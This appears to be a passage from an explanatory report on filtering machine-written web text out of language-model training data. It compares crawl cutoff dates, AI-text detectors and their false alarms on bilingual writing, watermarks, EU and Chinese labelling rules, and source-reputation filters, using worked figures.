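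The safest date to use is the day the archive captured the page, since publishers can put any date they like on a page. When He and Govindan extracted dates from pages, they discarded 2.5% as clearly wrong, including dates later than the capture. Many pages give no usable date. *ORQA* (2026), a test of language models' professional knowledge, could not date the sources of 261 of 480 questions (54.4%) from their web addresses or from what was known about the sites. Capture dates avoid this problem, but using them excludes any old page that Common Crawl first found after the cut-off.

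The main drawback of a cutoff date is losing everything published after it. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 2% of pages were machine-written in February 2023, 11% in January 2025 and 24% in August 2026. A developer that stopped collecting text in January 2025 would get two more years of news than one that stopped at ChatGPT's launch, and its newest crawl would have less than half the machine-written share of the August 2026 crawl.

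Leading developers train on text from well after 2022. *ORQA* lists training cut-offs of October 2023 for GPT-4o, September 2024 for GPT-5.2, January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and March 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these dates come from company documentation and others are estimated from release dates. A developer could compromise by taking most of its text from old crawls and adding recent pages only from sources it has checked in some other way.

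An early cut-off also does little about text written for machines, because the old crawls are full of search spam that people wrote.

### Running a detector over the crawl

A developer that wants recent pages can run a detector on each one and drop those it flags. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| Detector | Machine-written pages left | Human-written pages left | Machine-written share of the corpus |
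|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| Catches 80% | 4.8 | 75.2 | 6% |
| Catches 14% | 20.6 | 75.2 | 21.5% |

The weaker detector achieves very little, and 18% of the pages it removes are human-written, compared with 4% for the stronger one. Its low catch rate is realistic for a cheap detector applied to text from a new model. With Binoculars, He and Govindan caught as few as one in seven of the sites they had made with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

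Adjusting a detector to flag less human writing makes it miss more machine text. He and Govindan cite a test in which reducing Binoculars' false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine text it missed from 20% to 27%. In the example above, the 1% setting would keep three more human-written pages out of every 100 crawled, but 7.9% of the resulting corpus would be machine-written instead of 6.2%.

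Better detection can be expensive. Checking 15 pages from each of 100,000 sites, or 1.5 million pages in total, costs about $300 with Binoculars and over $100,000 with Pangram, according to He and Govindan. Visokay and colleagues report that an average Common Crawl archive since 2019 has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to classify. At those rates, checking one archive would cost about $320,000 with Binoculars and more than $100 million with Pangram. A large developer could negotiate a lower price or train its own detector, and it would only need to check pages that had passed its cheaper filters. Even $320,000 could be too much for a university team.

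Publishers who know which free detector a corpus's builders use can also run it on a draft and keep rewriting until the draft passes.

### Whose writing does a detector remove?

Wrongly removing 1% of the human-written pages in an average archive would discard about 12 million pages. Losing that many at random would hardly affect a model, but detectors make more mistakes on some writers' work than on others'.

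Detectors are especially likely to mistake human-written pages for machine text when the pages combine English with another language. Open Pangram's false-alarm rate on such pages was about 28.5%, according to Visokay and colleagues. About 20 of every 100 pages that combine English with another language are now machine-written. If the detector still had that false-alarm rate and caught 72% of the machine-written pages, its rate on English test texts, it would remove about 14 machine-written pages and 23 human-written ones from every 100. A developer could set a stricter threshold for these pages to remove fewer human-written ones, but would then catch fewer machine-written ones too.

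Filtering could remove human writing in small languages and still leave most of the machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector Binoculars caught only about 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. Even with few false alarms, such a filter would lower the machine-written share of non-English pages only from 17% to about 15%. Research cited by He and Govindan shows that much of the web in smaller languages is machine-translated. Removing all of it might leave a developer with too little text to train on, but keeping it would teach the model a translation program's mistakes.

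People writing in a second language may also be at greater risk, because a limited vocabulary can make their wording more predictable. Many also use a chatbot to correct their grammar, which can be enough to trigger a detector.

It can be hard to determine whether a machine wrote even a single text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organizers had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote their paper. Writers whose pages a training filter removes would probably never learn of the removal, let alone get a review.

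### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a model leaves in text as it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. Normally, the choice depends on a random number. With a watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can later test whether the text fits the pattern.

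In a simplified version of the test, the key labels each possible next word heads or tails, and the model picks heads more often than tails. The labels depend on the preceding words, so "overcast" may be heads in one sentence and tails in the next, and the model doesn't use the word more often overall. People who don't know the key pick heads about half the time. Suppose the model picks heads 60% of the time.

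| Length of text | Heads expected from a person | Heads expected from the model | Chance of a person reaching the model's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 words | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

A 0.3% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for checking one essay, but across a whole crawl it could remove over three million human-written pages. If a developer accepted only one false alarm per million pages, a typical watermarked page would need about 565 words for the watermark to be detected.

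Editing weakens the pattern. If the key uses the four preceding words and an editor changes every tenth word, each change disrupts the labels for five words, so half of the labels become random and the share of heads falls from 60% to 55%. The page then needs about four times as many words for the same certainty, or roughly 2,260. Rewriting the whole text with a model that has no watermark removes the pattern.

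Some text has little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code allow fewer choices than a chatty blog post.

Watermarks can also appear in human work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate a press release could end up with a watermarked document. Anthropic says light proofreading may change too few words to leave a detectable pattern. Translation is a bigger problem because Claude chooses every word. If a Basque journalist translated her own report into English with Claude, a filter that removed all watermarked text would discard her reporting.

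A corpus builder also needs access to the detectors, and each company has its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, media, independent researchers, educational organizations and some others. A university building an open corpus might qualify, but a rival laboratory probably would not. Each company can still check a crawl for its own watermark, which would help keep its models from training on their own output.

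The largest gap is text that never had a watermark. Anthropic announced its text watermark only in August 2026, so it can't help identify the Claude text already in older crawls. The watermark may also be unreliable on several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, when a developer changes the settings that control how words are chosen. People who run an open model on their own computers can avoid watermarking unless the watermark is built into the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

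If half of new machine-written pages came from watermarked models and two-thirds of those kept a readable watermark, checking for every company's watermark would catch one-third of new machine-written pages. Removing that proportion from a crawl that was 24% machine-written would reduce the machine-written share to about 17%.

### Labels required by law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

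The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out voluntary rules for complying with the law. By 18 November, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for AI providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list, but the law still applies to any generative AI system they offer in the EU.

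According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft of the code suggested building watermarks into the weights of open models, which would have made the watermarks harder to switch off. The final code only encourages companies to watermark at the model level.

For plain text longer than 200 tokens, the code requires only a watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Kalina Bontcheva, one of the experts who led the drafting, put that length at roughly 150 words. She was answering critics who said watermarks make writing worse, and argued that quality suffers only in shorter texts.

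Web pages, PDFs and other structured files also need a digitally signed record in their metadata (the hidden information attached to a file), which a crawler could use. A finished page generated by an AI website builder should carry a signed statement that AI was involved. Common Crawl archives the page's code, so a corpus builder could read the statement before extracting the text.

However, labels will miss many pages. A heating contractor who pastes a chatbot's article about boilers into his website copies the words but not the metadata. Site owners can also delete a label, and those who want their pages in training data have good reason to. The code states that signatories should prohibit deliberate removal in their terms of use, but acknowledges that they can't guarantee compliance. The lack of a valid signature is therefore hardly any evidence that a person wrote the page, although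 the presence of one is good evidence of AI involvement.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to use one another's watermark detectors. One option is a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which company's detector to use, so a corpus builder would not have to run every detector on every page. Companies can choose other options, such as a shared detection service.

The EU's rules on visible labels cover much less text. They apply to machine-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and the European Commission exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. The boiler article and a ranking of dog trailers would not normally need a label, but a machine-written news site would unless it qualified for the exemption. Freshfields notes that publishers claiming the exemption must document their review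 process but need not keep a record of each review.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on some kinds of content and hidden labels in file metadata, and online platforms must check for the hidden labels. Copying and pasting text removes the metadata, but a crawler could still read a notice that the platform itself adds to a post.

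The EU code requires companies to mark what their systems generate, but not to look for those marks when choosing training data.

### Preferring well-linked sources

Developers can favour sites they trust instead of judging each page separately. Zhang and colleagues, who traced crawler traps and poisoned text into training pipelines, recommend checking either the content or the provenance of its sources. Using links from other sites to measure trust takes little work because Common Crawl already publishes a map of links between domains.

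The estimates from Visokay and colleagues show how much text this would cost.

| Pages kept | Share of all pages | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| All six tiers | 100% | 24% |
| The four best-linked tiers | 29% | Roughly 18% |
| The top tier only | 2.7% | 11.6% |

The 18% is a rough calculation from their other figures. Even the top tier has a higher machine-written share than the 6% left by a detector that catches 80%. One reason may be that the tier includes platforms such as WordPress.org and Yahoo, where the domain's good reputation is weak evidence about any single page. Pages on .gov and .edu domains have a lower share, about 6%, but they contain little text about dog trailers or pizza restaurants for a model to learn from.

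A strict rule would hurt small sites the most. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains, including a German hair salon, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Excluding them would remove much of the web's local knowledge, and possibly the only pages on some rare subjects. The rule would also give publishers another reason to buy links or take over old domains that already have links.

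Source preference works better alongside a detector. If a developer kept the four best-linked tiers and then ran the detector that catches 80%, the remaining text would be about 4% machine-written. The developer could also keep pages from small sites and apply a stricter detector threshold to them, but this would remove more of their human writing.

### What developers say they do

Most of the available accounts come from open projects, which have taken different approaches. Hugging Face kept the newest crawls in FineWeb after checking for drastic harm and finding none, while TildeOpen's developers blocked the Pravda network's domains, a form of source preference.

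*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small mathematics model, says that about 40% of the filtered web text in its training corpus consists of synthetic rewrites of pages from the same crawl. The developers tried to remove logical errors, stray formatting and text in other languages, which are problems of quality rather than origin. Most of the web pages they did not rewrite date from before 2025, which limits the amount of recent machine-written text in the training data, whether or not the developers intended this.

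It is much harder to find out what the largest companies do. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open corpus, gathers what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's training data in footnotes and appendices. OpenAI said the data came from the Internet and outside suppliers, and mostly dated from before September 2021. Machine-written pages were rare then, so the company had little reason to filter them out. OpenAI and its competitors have since included data from years when such pages were common, but their filters are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of this text they remove.

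Companies could report the share of pages that a named detector flags as machine-written in the raw crawl and in the finished corpus, without publishing their filters. If the share fell from 24% to 8%, outsiders would know that the filters removed machine-written pages much more often than human ones.

### Is origin the wrong test?

Some would object that developers should judge a text by its usefulness rather than by who wrote it. Synthetic data made for training has improved models in many experiments, and people were writing worthless web pages long before ChatGPT. A filter that removed every machine-written page would discard a chatbot's clear, correct explanation of why boilers whistle but keep a human spammer's list of keywords.

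Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, offer some theoretical support for this objection. Their filter selects good samples from a model's own output for the next round of training, without needing new human-written data in each round. If the selected samples pull the model back towards the truth strongly enough, errors don't build up:

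error after a round = (1 − pull) × error before it + new random error

Suppose the pull is 10% and each round adds the same amount of random error. After 50 rounds without a filter, the average squared error would be 50 times what one round adds. With the filter, it would be about 5.3 times that amount.

Han and colleagues go further and say the error can shrink towards zero even if the amount of data per round stays constant. However, their proof assumes that the new random error shrinks to zero, which they justify by assuming the dataset grows. They also worked with simple distributions like the bell curve, and their filter learned from samples already labelled good or bad. On the web, a developer would need some way to get those labels. To label an article about a little-known company, for example, somebody would have to know which of its claims were true.

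Origin should not be the only test, but until developers can easily check facts across billions of pages, it gives them information that a page's wording does not. A developer that knew one model had written ten articles from the same page could count them as one source. It could also limit the share of machine-written text and adjust that limit by experiment, as developers already do with synthetic data they use deliberately.

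Developers could use records of origin without banning machine-written text from training data. They could store each page with its capture date, detector score, watermark result and any signed label, and decide how to use these records when they train a model. If the detector later proved unreliable for bilingual pages, they could restore those pages. That would be much harder if they had deleted the pages years earlier and the owners had since taken them offline.

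Even with perfect records of authorship, a filter that removes machine-written text would keep Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, because he wrote it himself. To keep its claims out of a model, a developer would have to check whether the contest took place.
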